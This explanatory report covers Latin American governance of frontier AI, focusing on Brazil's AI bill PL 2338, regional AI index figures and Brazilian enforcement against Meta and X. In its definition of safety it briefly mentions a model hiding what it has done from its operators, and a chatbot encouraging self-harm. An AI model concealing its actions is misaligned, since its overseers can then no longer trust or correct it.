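# Latin American States and the Governance of Frontier AI

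## Frontier AI and where Latin America stands

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies train them, nearly all in the United States and China, and no company or government in Latin America does. Many people in the region use these models, and its governments have had to decide what to ask of companies whose headquarters, engineers and computers are elsewhere. Their responses include draft laws (Brazil's Senate passed a general AI bill, PL 2338, in December 2024), regulators' orders, national strategies, regional declarations and positions taken at the United Nations.

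### Frontier models, safety and governance

Frontier models are general-purpose, unlike older AI such as a bank's fraud detector, which does one job. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini can draft a contract, write software, translate, interpret a photograph and, increasingly, carry out a long task by operating a computer without supervision. To make such a model, a company first trains a very large neural network on text, images and computer code to predict what comes next. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. The process uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is the main reason few companies attempt it.

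A model that was at the frontier in 2024 is unremarkable now. Legislators who need a fixed threshold have tended to base it on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a threshold is easy to apply but becomes outdated as more models exceed it each year. Defining the frontier relative to the best current models avoids this problem but gives regulators nothing to measure.

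In December 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow some months behind, and they lead among companies that let anyone download their models. Latin American governments are trying to influence these companies, known as the frontier developers.

People often confuse the safety of these models with their governance. Safety means preventing harm from the models themselves, such as a model helping an amateur break into a hospital's network or hiding what it has done from the people running it. The work is largely technical. Engineers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, test its abilities before release (model evaluation), monitor it afterwards and guard its files against theft. Governance means the rules and institutions around the models, including laws,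 regulators, courts, technical standards, treaties and the terms on which public bodies buy software.

If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, retraining it so that it stops is safety work, while legally requiring the developer to report the case, and fining it for failing to, is governance. The two overlap because a law can order safety work. Any state with a legislature can write rules, but testing a frontier model takes access to the model, specialist staff and a lot of computing power. A state without these has to rely on tests by the developer or a foreign institute. Much AI governance concerns privacy, copyright, discrimination, jobs or competition, which have little to do with safety in this sense.

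### The region in figures

The fullest regional figures come from the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA, its Spanish initials). Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produces it with the United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), and they presented the fourth edition on 20 October 2026. It scores 20 countries on a 100-point scale, using 126 indicators (Belaich, 2026, *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial*) under three headings: enabling factors such as connectivity and talent; research, development and adoption; and governance. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay led, as they had in 2025.

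The table lists the scores from Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* alongside each country's World Bank income group.

| Country | ILIA 2026 score | World Bank income group |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 71.4 | High |
| Brazil | 68.4 | Upper-middle |
| Uruguay | 67.0 | High |
| Colombia | 56.8 | Upper-middle |
| Costa Rica | 56.0 | High |
| Argentina | 55.6 | Upper-middle |
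| Peru | 52.7 | Upper-middle |
| Mexico | 52.0 | Upper-middle |
| Ecuador | 51.8 | Upper-middle |
| Dominican Republic | 45.1 | Upper-middle |
| Panama | 39.3 | High |
| El Salvador | 37.9 | Upper-middle |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 35.5 | High |

The other seven countries, Paraguay, Jamaica, Cuba, Guatemala, Bolivia, Honduras and Venezuela, scored below 35.

Most Latin Americans live in middle-income countries, but Chile, Uruguay, Panama and Costa Rica count as high-income. Costa Rica joined the high-income group in July 2025, after the World Bank raised its figure for the country's income per person from $13,850 to $15,620. Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Peru are in the Bank's upper-middle band, which in the list for the year to June 2026 ran from $4,496 to $13,935 of national income per person. Bolivia, Honduras, Nicaragua and Haiti were in the lower-middle band, and the Bank has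 not classified Venezuela for several years because it lacks data. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) describes the next annual update, which moved six countries up a group and none down. None of the six is Latin American, so the groups in the table hold until the end of June 2027.

Income predicts the AI score only loosely. Panama, a high-income country, scores more than 12 points below Ecuador, and Colombia scores slightly higher than Costa Rica. The score also does not measure a country's power over a frontier developer. Chile ranks first largely because it is well prepared to use and research AI, but it owns only a small share of the region's computing capacity.

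Brazil has 92 per cent of the processing capacity in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026). El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) leads with the same figure. TeleSemana, a telecommunications trade outlet, also reports that Germany's capacity is 29 times Brazil's, which, taken at face value, is about 27 times that of the whole region. Even if Germany had a tenth of the world's capacity, which is well above its real share, the region would have less than 0.4 per cent. The 29-fold figure is loose, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it is enough to rule out training a frontier model on the computers the region now has.

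Using a model takes far less computing than training one. At the launch of the index, Raúl Katz, formerly of Columbia University, judged that the region already has enough infrastructure for the inference (running trained models) it will need around 2030. The shortage therefore mainly limits who can build models. CENIA and ECLAC concluded that no country in the region could become technologically self-sufficient alone, and they favour shared projects such as Latam-GPT, a public language model.

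Funding is also short. According to the 2025 edition of the index, the region accounts for just over 1 per cent of world AI investment but 6.6 per cent of world output. Brazil spends more on research and development than any of its neighbours, at 1.19 per cent of its GDP. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Latin America and the Caribbean urged to take ownership of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 edition, 85 per cent of the 20 countries have a national AI strategy in force or in preparation, and 75 per cent have formally put an institution in charge of AI. But only Brazil and Colombia have explicitly set aside a budget.

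The region looks much bigger as a user of AI. ECLAC estimated in 2025 that Latin America and the Caribbean account for 14 per cent of the world's visits to AI services and 11 per cent of its internet users. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025) also ranks the region third in the world for downloads of generative AI apps, which produce text or images. Visits and downloads measure interest rather than revenue, though, and a free chatbot user is worth much less to a developer than a subscriber.

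Estimates of AI adoption depend on who is counted. *IA avanza en América Latina* (Pacheco Pazmiño, 2026) put it at 17 per cent for the region as a whole. Among businesses, ILIA 2026 found that 27.6 per cent of large companies, 12.8 per cent of medium-sized ones and 6.8 per cent of small ones used AI. Uruguay led in all three groups. Cost holds some users back. Mobile networks cover 95 per cent of the population and 80 per cent use the internet, but fixed broadband costs on average 4.7 per cent of monthly income per person, against a recommended ceiling of 2 per cent. ECLAC's head, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, warned at the launch that a region which takes up AI passively may end up more dependent and more unequal.

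### Leverage, and how foreign models arrive

Leverage is the ability to change what a developer does by making refusal costly or agreement worthwhile. In rough terms, a developer gives way when compliance costs it less than it would lose by refusing, counting fines, lost customers and any benefit the state has offered. A rule is not leverage by itself. A company with no office, no bank account and few paying customers in a country can ignore a fine there for a long time, and a tax break for a data centre that the company would have built anyway buys nothing. A state has five possible sources of leverage:

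1. Access to a market: a state can open its consumers, companies and ministries to a developer, or shut the developer out.
2. Legal penalties: regulators and courts can fine a developer, suspend its service or make it pay for damage.
3. Physical resources: data centres need electricity, water and land, and chips need minerals, all of which a state can grant, price or withhold.
4. Votes and coalitions: states that act together can shape treaties, standards and United Nations resolutions that none of them could shape alone.
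5. Technical knowledge: people who can find faults in a model, for example in how it handles Portuguese or Quechua, have something that developers and other regulators want.

On 2 December 2026, in São Paulo, Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted eLAC2028, a new regional digital and AI agenda. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* reports that Marco Llinás, who directs ECLAC's work on productive development, told reporters there that cheap, clean energy was an advantage in attracting data centres, but that host countries should keep some say over how the data in them are managed. He also urged governments to speak with one voice abroad and to buy from several suppliers. Buying from several suppliers gives governments leverage because they can threaten to switch.

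How useful a source of leverage is depends on how the model reaches its users, because the route determines which company a regulator can act against. The simplest route is the developer's own app or website. A user in Lima opens an account with OpenAI or DeepSeek and asks a question, and the developer's servers, usually abroad, compute the answer. The developer holds the user's personal data and takes any payment, so a data protection or consumer authority can write to it directly. If the company doesn't respond, the state can order internet providers to block the service. Meta's assistant in WhatsApp reaches users in much the same way, but Meta also has a large advertising business in the region that it could lose.

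Companies and public bodies more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A bank in Bogotá might build a customer assistant that passes each question to a foreign developer's servers and returns the answer under the bank's own name. The customer may never learn whose model produced it. Colombia's regulators can regulate the bank effectively but have little power over the developer, whose only tie to the country may be its contract with the bank. Rules for companies that deploy AI work well enough in this case, but they affect the developer only if enough local customers refuse to buy without assurances such as test results or a promise to report serious incidents.

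Large customers can also get many of the same models through cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this business outside China, and each sells access to other companies' models as well as its own. Because they have data centres, subsidiaries and government contracts in Latin America, a ministry can put pressure on them by writing conditions into a public tender or a building permit. This pressure reaches the model's developer only indirectly, unless the developer is also the cloud provider, as Google is.

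The last route is open weights. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers. When a developer publishes them, a university in Montevideo can download the model, run it on its own machines and adapt it to Uruguayan needs. Users' questions stay on those machines, and the developer cannot cut the university off or raise the price. But the developer cannot fix faults in copies already downloaded, and if it sells nothing in Uruguay, a regulator there has little leverage over it. In practice, any duty to test the model or report an incident falls on whoever runs the copy.

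A single model often reaches a country by several of these routes at once. If a regulator blocks an app, the same model may still be available through a local bank's assistant or a cloud contract, so an order meant to change the developer's conduct has to account for all these routes.

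## Brazil's AI bill

PL 2338 would place duties on the companies that make general-purpose models as well as on the banks, hospitals and ministries that use them. It would therefore apply to a frontier developer whether its model was offered in Brazil through an app, an API or a cloud contract. It is still a bill, and no frontier developer has had to change its conduct because of it.

### The bill's path

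In 2021 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed a short AI bill made up mostly of principles. Senators worried that the bill was moving too fast and did too little about the risks, according to The Brazilian Report, so the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to write a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, led the commission, which delivered a report and a new draft in December 2022. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the draft as PL 2338 in 2023.

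A temporary committee of senators took over. Its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, was responsible for writing the report and the text to be voted on. The committee planned to vote in July 2024, but Brasil de Fato reported that its chair, Carlos Viana, postponed the vote while Google, Meta and Brazil's National Confederation of Industry (CNI) were resisting the text. The committee held thirteen public hearings, and the last, in September 2024, included a lawyer for the CNI and a Washington lobby group for technology companies.

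The committee approved a revised version on 5 December 2024. In the transcript, the chair thanks Pacheco for working personally towards a consensus (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) gave the text a strong chance of passing on the Senate floor, and the Senate passed it on 10 December. The official log lists four senators against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Gomes rejected every floor amendment that its author had not already withdrawn. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

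The Chamber set up a special committee, which held twelve hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The organisation also sent the deputies its own proposed wording in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025). The committee then held a seminar in Fortaleza on 24 November, which Carneiro and Fernandes summarise in *Informação Técnica*.

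The Chamber's leaders planned to vote in May 2026, but no vote took place that month. On 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed it again. He said the deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first, Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The vote was held up by the report of the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, which was unfinished according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). Motta had a procedural reason to want a deal with the Senate, because a Senate bill amended by the deputies goes back there, and the senators can reject the changes one by one.

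In late August, PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) presented the bill as one of the projects Ribeiro was following during the election campaign. On 1 October, three days before the first round, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

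The current Congress sits until the end of January 2027. The Chamber's rules then shelve most unfinished bills, but not those that came from the Senate or the president, so PL 2338 would carry over. Its special committee would dissolve, and the new Chamber would have to form another or send the bill straight to the floor.

### The companion bill

The Senate text of PL 2338 has a flaw that members of Congress cannot fix by themselves. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may introduce a bill that creates federal executive bodies or gives them new duties. A senator introduced PL 2338, which makes the data protection authority (ANPD) the coordinator of the new system of AI regulators (SIA) and lets it write rules and impose fines. The Supreme Court strikes down laws with this defect even when the president has signed them.

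The senators evidently saw the problem, because Article 45 only authorises the executive to set up the SIA and leaves the list of member bodies to a later executive act. But the articles that follow still give ANPD specific powers. If the bill became law in this form, a developer fined by ANPD could ask a court to annul the fine by arguing that ANPD never validly received the power to impose it. If the court agreed, the bill's duties might remain in force with nobody able to enforce them.

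In December 2025 the government of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a companion bill that establishes the SIA and gives ANPD its coordinating role. Because the bill comes from the president, it removes the objection that would otherwise leave the regulator's powers under PL 2338 open to challenge. But the regulators will have few new rules to enforce unless PL 2338 also becomes law.

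### Risk levels, regulators and fines

The final Senate text (National Congress of Brazil, 2024) applies to three kinds of company or public body. Developers make an AI system to sell, give away or use in their own services. Distributors make it available for others to use. Deployers (*aplicadores*) use it in their own name or for their own benefit. The bill calls all three "AI agents", which here does not mean AI software that acts by itself.

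PL 2338 is risk-based, and most duties depend on what a system is for. In a preliminary assessment, a company judges the risk level of its own system before putting it on the market. Article 12 makes this assessment optional for most systems. It was compulsory until Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, a report he read on 28 November 2024, made it a good practice that counts in a company's favour when regulators set penalties. When senators sought further cuts, Gomes refused in another *Complementação de Voto*, of 3 December, saying he had already loosened the assessment rules considerably out of respect for economic freedom. Skipping the assessment does not exempt a company from the stricter duties, because regulators can demand one, reclassify the system after hearing the company, and order a fuller study.

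Article 13 bans some uses outright:

- systems meant to induce people to harm themselves or others, or to exploit their vulnerabilities to that end;
- systems that predict from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime;
- systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material;
- scoring of citizens by public authorities, where it is illegitimate or disproportionate, to decide their access to services;
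- autonomous weapons;
- live remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, in public places, with exceptions that include searches for missing people and fugitives.

Article 1 narrows the weapons ban by exempting systems developed and used solely for national defence. Article 13 directly affects frontier developers because it requires developers to take measures to prevent their systems from being used for the banned purposes. A company whose image generator produced abuse material therefore could not simply blame the user.

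Article 14 lists twelve high-risk uses, including control of power and water networks, student selection, hiring and dismissal, access to essential services, assistance to judges in establishing facts, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and border control. Even in these fields, a system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task or has no influence on the decision. Regulators may add uses after public participation and an analysis of the effects. Their criteria include "high potential for systemic damage, such as to cybersecurity".

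People affected by a high-risk system have the right to receive an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. The developer must test the system, log how it operates and give the deployer the information it needs. The deployer must document its own testing, the degree of human supervision and its measures against discrimination.

High-risk systems also need an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the effects on fundamental rights and of the measures that would prevent or reverse harm. A company must complete the assessment before the system goes into use and update it throughout the system's life. The developer shares it with the regulator, and the conclusions become public, except for trade secrets.

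The sector determines which regulator receives all this. The SIA is a network with no single headquarters. Sectoral authorities, such as the health or banking regulator, write the specific rules for their field, decide exactly which systems are high-risk and supervise them. ANPD writes the general rules with the other authorities, represents Brazil in international AI bodies and, under Article 47, has full powers wherever no sectoral regulator exists. It already issues orders to AI companies under data protection law. The SIA also includes a standing council for cooperation between regulators and a committee of scientists. Business asked for three seats in the SIA, but Gomes refused because it coordinates public bodies and does not represent interest groups.

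The penalties in Article 50 run from a warning to permanent suspension of the system. A fine may not exceed R$50 million per violation or, for a company, 2 per cent of its group's gross revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes. Read together, these limits mean that a group would risk the full R$50 million only if its Brazilian revenue reached R$2.5 billion. At 5.5 reais to the dollar, the maximum fine is about US$9 million, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Suspension of a service is the more serious threat to a company that values the Brazilian market. Regulators must impose it, together with a fine, on a company that develops, supplies or uses a banned system.

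### The articles on general-purpose and generative AI

Sorting AI systems by use does not work well for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The committee draft dealt with these models in Articles 29 to 33, and the final text keeps all but Article 31.

Article 29 makes a preliminary assessment compulsory for every developer of a general-purpose or generative system. In the assessment, the developer must check the uses it can reasonably expect against the high-risk criteria and identify any potential systemic risk. It must also document how it built the system.

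Article 30 applies only where there is systemic risk, which the bill defines as potential adverse effects with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Before offering such a system commercially, the developer must describe the model and document the tests it ran to find and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, along with the risks it could not remove. It must use only lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data, limit energy use and waste, and write instructions that other companies can follow. These duties apply to both open-weight models and models offered through an API. The developer may follow a code of good practice to show that it complies.

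Article 31 of the committee draft set out a duty to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information, freedom of expression and access to information. Senator Marcos Rogério proposed deleting it, and the final text contains no such duty.

**Article 32** covers models that other companies build on, for instance through an API. The developer must cooperate with those companies for as long as it provides and supports the service, so that they can reduce risks and respect people's rights. This duty is limited to the developer's own part in the supply chain.

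Article 33 lets ANPD, working with the other regulators, simplify or waive any of these obligations according to the risk and the state of the technology. ANPD also approves codes of conduct for general-purpose systems.

How much a frontier developer must do therefore depends on whether its model poses systemic risk. Gomes introduced the term in his November report to determine which models face the extra obligations, and he cited it in December when he rejected four amendments that would have confined the general-purpose duties to high-risk systems. The definition is vague. It would cover a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, because life and safety are fundamental rights in Brazil, but it might also cover a modest chatbot that gives thousands of people wrong advice about their welfare benefits. Developers make the first judgement and have an incentive to find no systemic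 risk, so ANPD would have to build enough expertise to challenge them.

Some general rules would also apply to frontier developers whatever their risk level. Article 19 would require AI-generated images, audio, video and text to carry an identifier of their origin, as far as the technology allows. Article 42 would require companies to report serious incidents, including danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to the democratic process.

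Gomes put off rules for conversational systems. Senator Nelsinho Trad had proposed safety measures for AI that talks with users in natural language, which would have directly covered ChatGPT and its rivals. Gomes first rejected the proposal as too complex for this bill. A week later he accepted a small part of it, in a clause that requires the SIA to study periodically whether the law needs updating.

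### An American model in a Brazilian hospital

Suppose a developer in California sells a private hospital in Recife API access to a model. The hospital's engineers connect the model to patient records and scans, add their own instructions, and put the hospital's name on the resulting tool, which suggests diagnoses to doctors.

Before the hospital signs anything, the developer must have done the preliminary assessment under Article 29. Since people widely ask such models medical questions, the developer would struggle to argue that health was an unexpected use. If it finds systemic risk, it must also have its Article 30 documents ready before it sells access in Brazil. Its regulator would most likely be ANPD, because general-purpose models have no sectoral regulator and Article 47 makes ANPD responsible for anything without one.

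The hospital takes on more duties because it is both a developer and a deployer. It has made a new system under its own name and uses that system on its own patients. Article 18 would also make the hospital a developer, since anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system becomes its developer. Several senators tried to remove that rule, but Gomes kept it because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk.

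Under the bill, a diagnostic aid is high-risk if it poses a significant danger to patients' physical or mental integrity, as a tool that can miss a tumour surely does. A hospital must therefore test the tool, keep records, appoint people to supervise it and complete an impact assessment before doctors start to use it. The hospital may combine the assessment with the data protection report that existing law can require. A trial on real patients would not be exempt, because the exemption for research and testing does not cover tests in real conditions.

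All of this goes to the health regulator. PL 2338 does not name the sectoral authorities, but the obvious candidate is Anvisa, the federal agency that already approves software used as a medical device. If the hospital were public, or a company ran it for the state, Article 23 would also require it to record who used the tool and why, publish its preliminary assessment, and stop using the tool if the hospital could not substantially reduce the risks identified in the impact assessment.

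To write its assessment, the hospital needs information that only the developer has, such as how the model performs on medical questions in Portuguese. The hospital can request this information under Article 25, and Article 32 obliges the developer to cooperate, but trade secrets limit both provisions. The developer could send a general data sheet and claim that the rest is confidential, and neither the hospital's regulator nor the developer's is clearly in charge of settling the dispute. If the hospital had bought access through a cloud provider, the provider would be a distributor and would have to check that the system met the bill's requirements before passing it on.

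If the developer updates the model and the tool begins to miss a certain kind of fracture, the hospital must tell the health regulator and the other companies in the chain as soon as it learns of the problem. The regulator can order the hospital to act. A harmed patient could sue under consumer law, and the judge must reverse the burden of proof if how the AI works makes the case too hard for the patient to prove. The patient would probably sue the hospital, which has assets in Brazil. Whether the hospital could recover the money from the developer in California would depend largely on its contract.

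### What the bill omits on frontier safety

The bill was written mainly with rights and discrimination in mind, and the articles on general-purpose AI were added later. Four safeguards often discussed for frontier models are missing or weak.

Brazil's bill defines systemic risk without a computing threshold or any other numerical test, so a developer could not easily tell in advance whether it was covered. The EU's AI Act (European Union, 2024) also sorts systems by risk, but it uses a computing threshold for general-purpose models. The European Commission says this is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far. A model below the threshold can still qualify if its impact is equivalent.

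The bill does not require outside testing of a model before release. Article 30 requires developers to document the tests they ran, but does not specify which tests to run or what results would be unacceptable. Regulators may accredit assessors and may audit systems that are high-risk or produce significant legal effects, but a general-purpose model does not automatically fall into either category. A proposed Brazilian AI safety institute could do some of the testing.

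Article 17 imposes a general duty to keep systems secure, and other laws on cybersecurity continue to apply. Neither addresses the theft of a frontier model's weights, which would let the thief run the model without any of its safeguards.

The Article 30 paperwork must exist before a model is released, but no authority has to read it or approve the launch. ANPD could take preventive measures if it had evidence of harm that would be hard to repair, and it could later suspend the service as a penalty. Article 1 exempts research and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so the bill does not cover models still in testing. It therefore does not cover accidents inside a laboratory, though a Brazilian regulator could hardly supervise those anyway.

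California's SB 53 is a useful comparison because it applies only to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with over US$500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks they see in models they use only internally, which PL 2338 does not cover.

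| | PL 2338 (final Senate text) | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In the Chamber of Deputies | In force; general-purpose duties since August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Which models face the strictest duties | Those with "systemic risk", with no numerical test | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 training operations, mainly from developers with over $500 million in revenue |
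| Testing by the developer | Document the tests done | Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Assess catastrophic risks under a published plan and publish a summary |
| Outside testing | Not required | Not required by the Act itself; the Commission can evaluate a model | Not required; the developer must disclose any role of outside testers |
| Security of weights | General duty to keep systems secure | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its hardware | Plan must cover protection of unreleased weights |
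| Serious incidents | Report by a deadline that regulators will set | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Power over release | No prior approval; suspension possible | No prior approval; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | None |
| Copyright in training data | Summary, right to refuse, payment | Summary, and a policy that respects refusals | None |
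| Largest fine on a general-purpose developer | 2% of Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Brazil's bill is stricter on copyright than the EU's and California's laws, and like the EU's, it covers far more everyday uses of AI than California's. It is the weakest of the three on dangerous capabilities. The Chamber could add a computing threshold and a duty to run specified tests in a few lines, using wording from the EU's law. Developers that already document such tests for the EU could submit the same documents in Brazil at little extra cost.

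### The disputes

The bill's most unusual demand is in Article 65, which requires companies to pay for the protected works they use in training. Owners may negotiate singly or collectively, and the price should reflect the size of the company and how far its output competes with the original. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, and Article 64 lets owners forbid the use of their works. Universities, museums, archives and libraries can mine texts for non-commercial research without infringing copyright, as long as they had lawful access and are not controlled by a company that supplies AI systems.

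Writers, musicians and publishers have a straightforward case. A model trained on their work can produce substitutes for it, and they can do little with a right to refuse if they cannot tell whether a developer has already copied the work. Rogério wanted to remove the whole copyright chapter, arguing that the subject was too complex for a general AI law and needed detailed, separate study. Other senators proposed narrower limits. Gomes accepted some of the changes but kept the right to payment.

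Two features weaken the payment right against frontier developers in particular. First, copyright owners who live in Brazil qualify, but those abroad qualify only if their own country gives Brazilians an equivalent right. An American newspaper would get nothing at present, which considerably reduces what developers would owe. Second, the copyright articles do not specify where the training has to take place, and copyright law normally applies country by country. OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that copying done on servers in Texas is a matter for American courts. A company that trains a Portuguese-language model in São Paulo could not argue this, so the charge might fall hardest on Brazil's own developers. The Chamber could deal with this by tying payment to the sale of the model in Brazil, although that would invite more of the trade pressure that the United States already applies to Brazil's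 digital rules.

The dispute over Article 31 was mainly about speech. Rogério and his allies objected to duties on information integrity because a regulator might use them to police opinions. They also got internet platforms' algorithms removed from the high-risk list. Gomes agreed that this entry was too vague and that the bill must never be used to restrict free expression. But he refused to remove harm to information integrity and democracy from the criteria for adding high-risk uses, noting that the United Nations and the G20 had adopted the concept of information integrity. An opinion article in Brasil de Fato blamed the retreat on lobbying and on concessions by Lula's government, ten days after Lula had called at the G20 for governance that limits AI's risks.

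Both sides overstate what Article 31 could have done. It required developers to identify foreseeable risks and did not list banned content, and a developer cannot reliably foresee what millions of users will do with a text generator. But its removal leaves Article 30, which applies only to systemic risk, as the main duty on model developers to look for harm. Generative systems below that level now need only the preliminary assessment.

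Workers' protections went through a similar bargain, though here Gomes turned down both sides. Rogério wanted to delete the guidelines on work as needless bureaucracy, while Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho wanted to guarantee human review of any automated decision to punish or dismiss an employee. Gomes kept the guidelines as a minimum and left the rest to the executive. Under Article 58, regulators and the labour ministry are to prepare guidance on job losses, training and collective bargaining, but the article binds no employer. Elsewhere, the bill classes hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk uses, and anyone affected by a high-risk system can request human review. That right depends on context and technical feasibility, so it is weaker than the guarantee Costa and Carvalho wanted.

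Companies fear that the cost of assessments, records and audits will burden firms that only use AI, and that vague categories will leave them unsure how the law applies to them. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, stops short of outright opposition. Its study of the Senate text finds that the lack of a specific law also creates legal uncertainty, and it favours clear rules that leave room for innovation. Gomes had by then conceded a good deal, making the preliminary assessment voluntary, removing large-scale use from the criteria for high risk, widening the exemption for testing and allowing simplified rules for several kinds of project. He described the result as a move away from the European approach, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 criticism of EU regulation.

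Neither Gomes nor FIEMG gave an estimate of compliance costs that would settle the matter. The hospital example suggests that most of the cost would fall on the hospitals, banks and schools that build high-risk tools. Each must write its own assessment and keep its own records, while the developer in California prepares one set of documents and reuses it for every customer in Brazil. Article 67 requires regulators to set lighter criteria for small companies and start-ups, and Article 32 could shift some of the work back to the developer if ANPD interprets the duty to cooperate broadly.

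## How Brazil applies existing law to foreign AI companies

Brazil has no AI law, but it has made several foreign AI companies change their practices. While the AI bill, PL 2338, is pending in the Chamber of Deputies, ANPD, consumer officials, federal prosecutors and the courts have relied on older laws on privacy, consumer safety, children and elections. These laws apply to any company that offers a service to people in Brazil, even if it has no office there. They have worked best against companies that also run a large social network in the country.

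### Meta's use of Brazilians' data

A new Meta privacy policy that took effect in Brazil in June 2024 allowed the company to train generative AI on public posts and photos from Facebook and Instagram, which can include people without accounts. On 2 July ANPD ordered Meta to stop immediately. The order covered all of Meta's products and also protected people who did not use them, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data* (2024).

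ANPD acted under the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), which requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. Meta claimed a "legitimate interest", a basis that does not require asking people first. ANPD objected that legitimate interest does not cover sensitive data such as religion, health or political opinions, which public posts often reveal. It also found that Meta had explained the change poorly, made refusing too difficult and taken children's data without proper safeguards. These findings were provisional. ANPD acted before finishing its inspection in order to prevent harm that would be hard to repair, since a company cannot easily remove someone's photos from a model already trained on them.

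Data Privacy Brasil's *Decisão da ANPD contra Meta é acertada* (2024) defended the order the same day as consistent with the LGPD and the rules of administrative procedure. Lima and Augustini's *O caso ANPD v. Meta* argues from the case that developers of generative AI must respect the LGPD's principles, including limits on the purpose and amount of data used, from the design stage onwards.

ANPD threatened Meta with a fine of R$50,000 a day, then about US$8,900. The Register's *Meta training AI models on citizen data gets a hard não* (2024) compared this with Meta's net income of $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2024. At that rate, a year of fines would have equaled a little over half an hour of Meta's profit.

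Meta called the order a setback for innovation and asked ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July ANPD refused but gave the company more time to prove it had complied, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy* (2024). A week later Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil.

ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after approving a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before using their data. It simplified the opt-out form and opened it to people without accounts. It also agreed not to use data from under-18s' accounts until ANPD reached a final decision. Meta's AI assistant launched in Brazil that October.

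ANPD's main gains were better information for users, an easier way to opt out and protection for minors. Meta kept its legal basis, so it could still use the data of adults who ignored the notice. Meta probably accepted the changes because of the size of the market. By ANPD's count, Facebook alone had about 102 million active users in Brazil, and Meta was about to offer them a new product. ANPD could also have ordered Meta to stop processing the data as a final penalty, which would have cost the company far more than the fine.

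Later in 2024, ANPD took up the same issue with the social network X. X's terms allowed it to use personal data "for any purpose", which ANPD considered too vague to be lawful, according to Brownpipe's *ANPD determina adequações ao X sobre proteção de dados pessoais no Brasil*. ANPD told X to define its purposes, explain the effects on users' privacy and leave data from private accounts out of AI training.

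### The Supreme Court's block of X

The same summer, X was in a much larger dispute with the Supreme Court. Justice Alexandre de Moraes had ordered it to block accounts that the court was investigating for attacks on democratic institutions. X refused and closed its Brazilian office, which left it without a legal representative in the country. On 30 August 2024 Moraes ordered internet providers to block the whole service, and a panel of five justices upheld the order unanimously. To collect X's fines, the court also froze the bank accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company.

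After a few weeks, X complied by blocking the accounts, appointing a representative and paying R$28.6 million in fines. Moraes restored the service on 8 October.

The powers the court used in this case would work equally well against a chatbot's app or website. Article 11 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law of 2014, applies Brazilian law to foreign companies that serve the Brazilian public. Article 12 allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a group's revenue in Brazil, and suspension or a ban. Any frontier developer thinking of ignoring a Brazilian order now has to consider that the courts have shut off a major American service, and that its owner complied to get it back.

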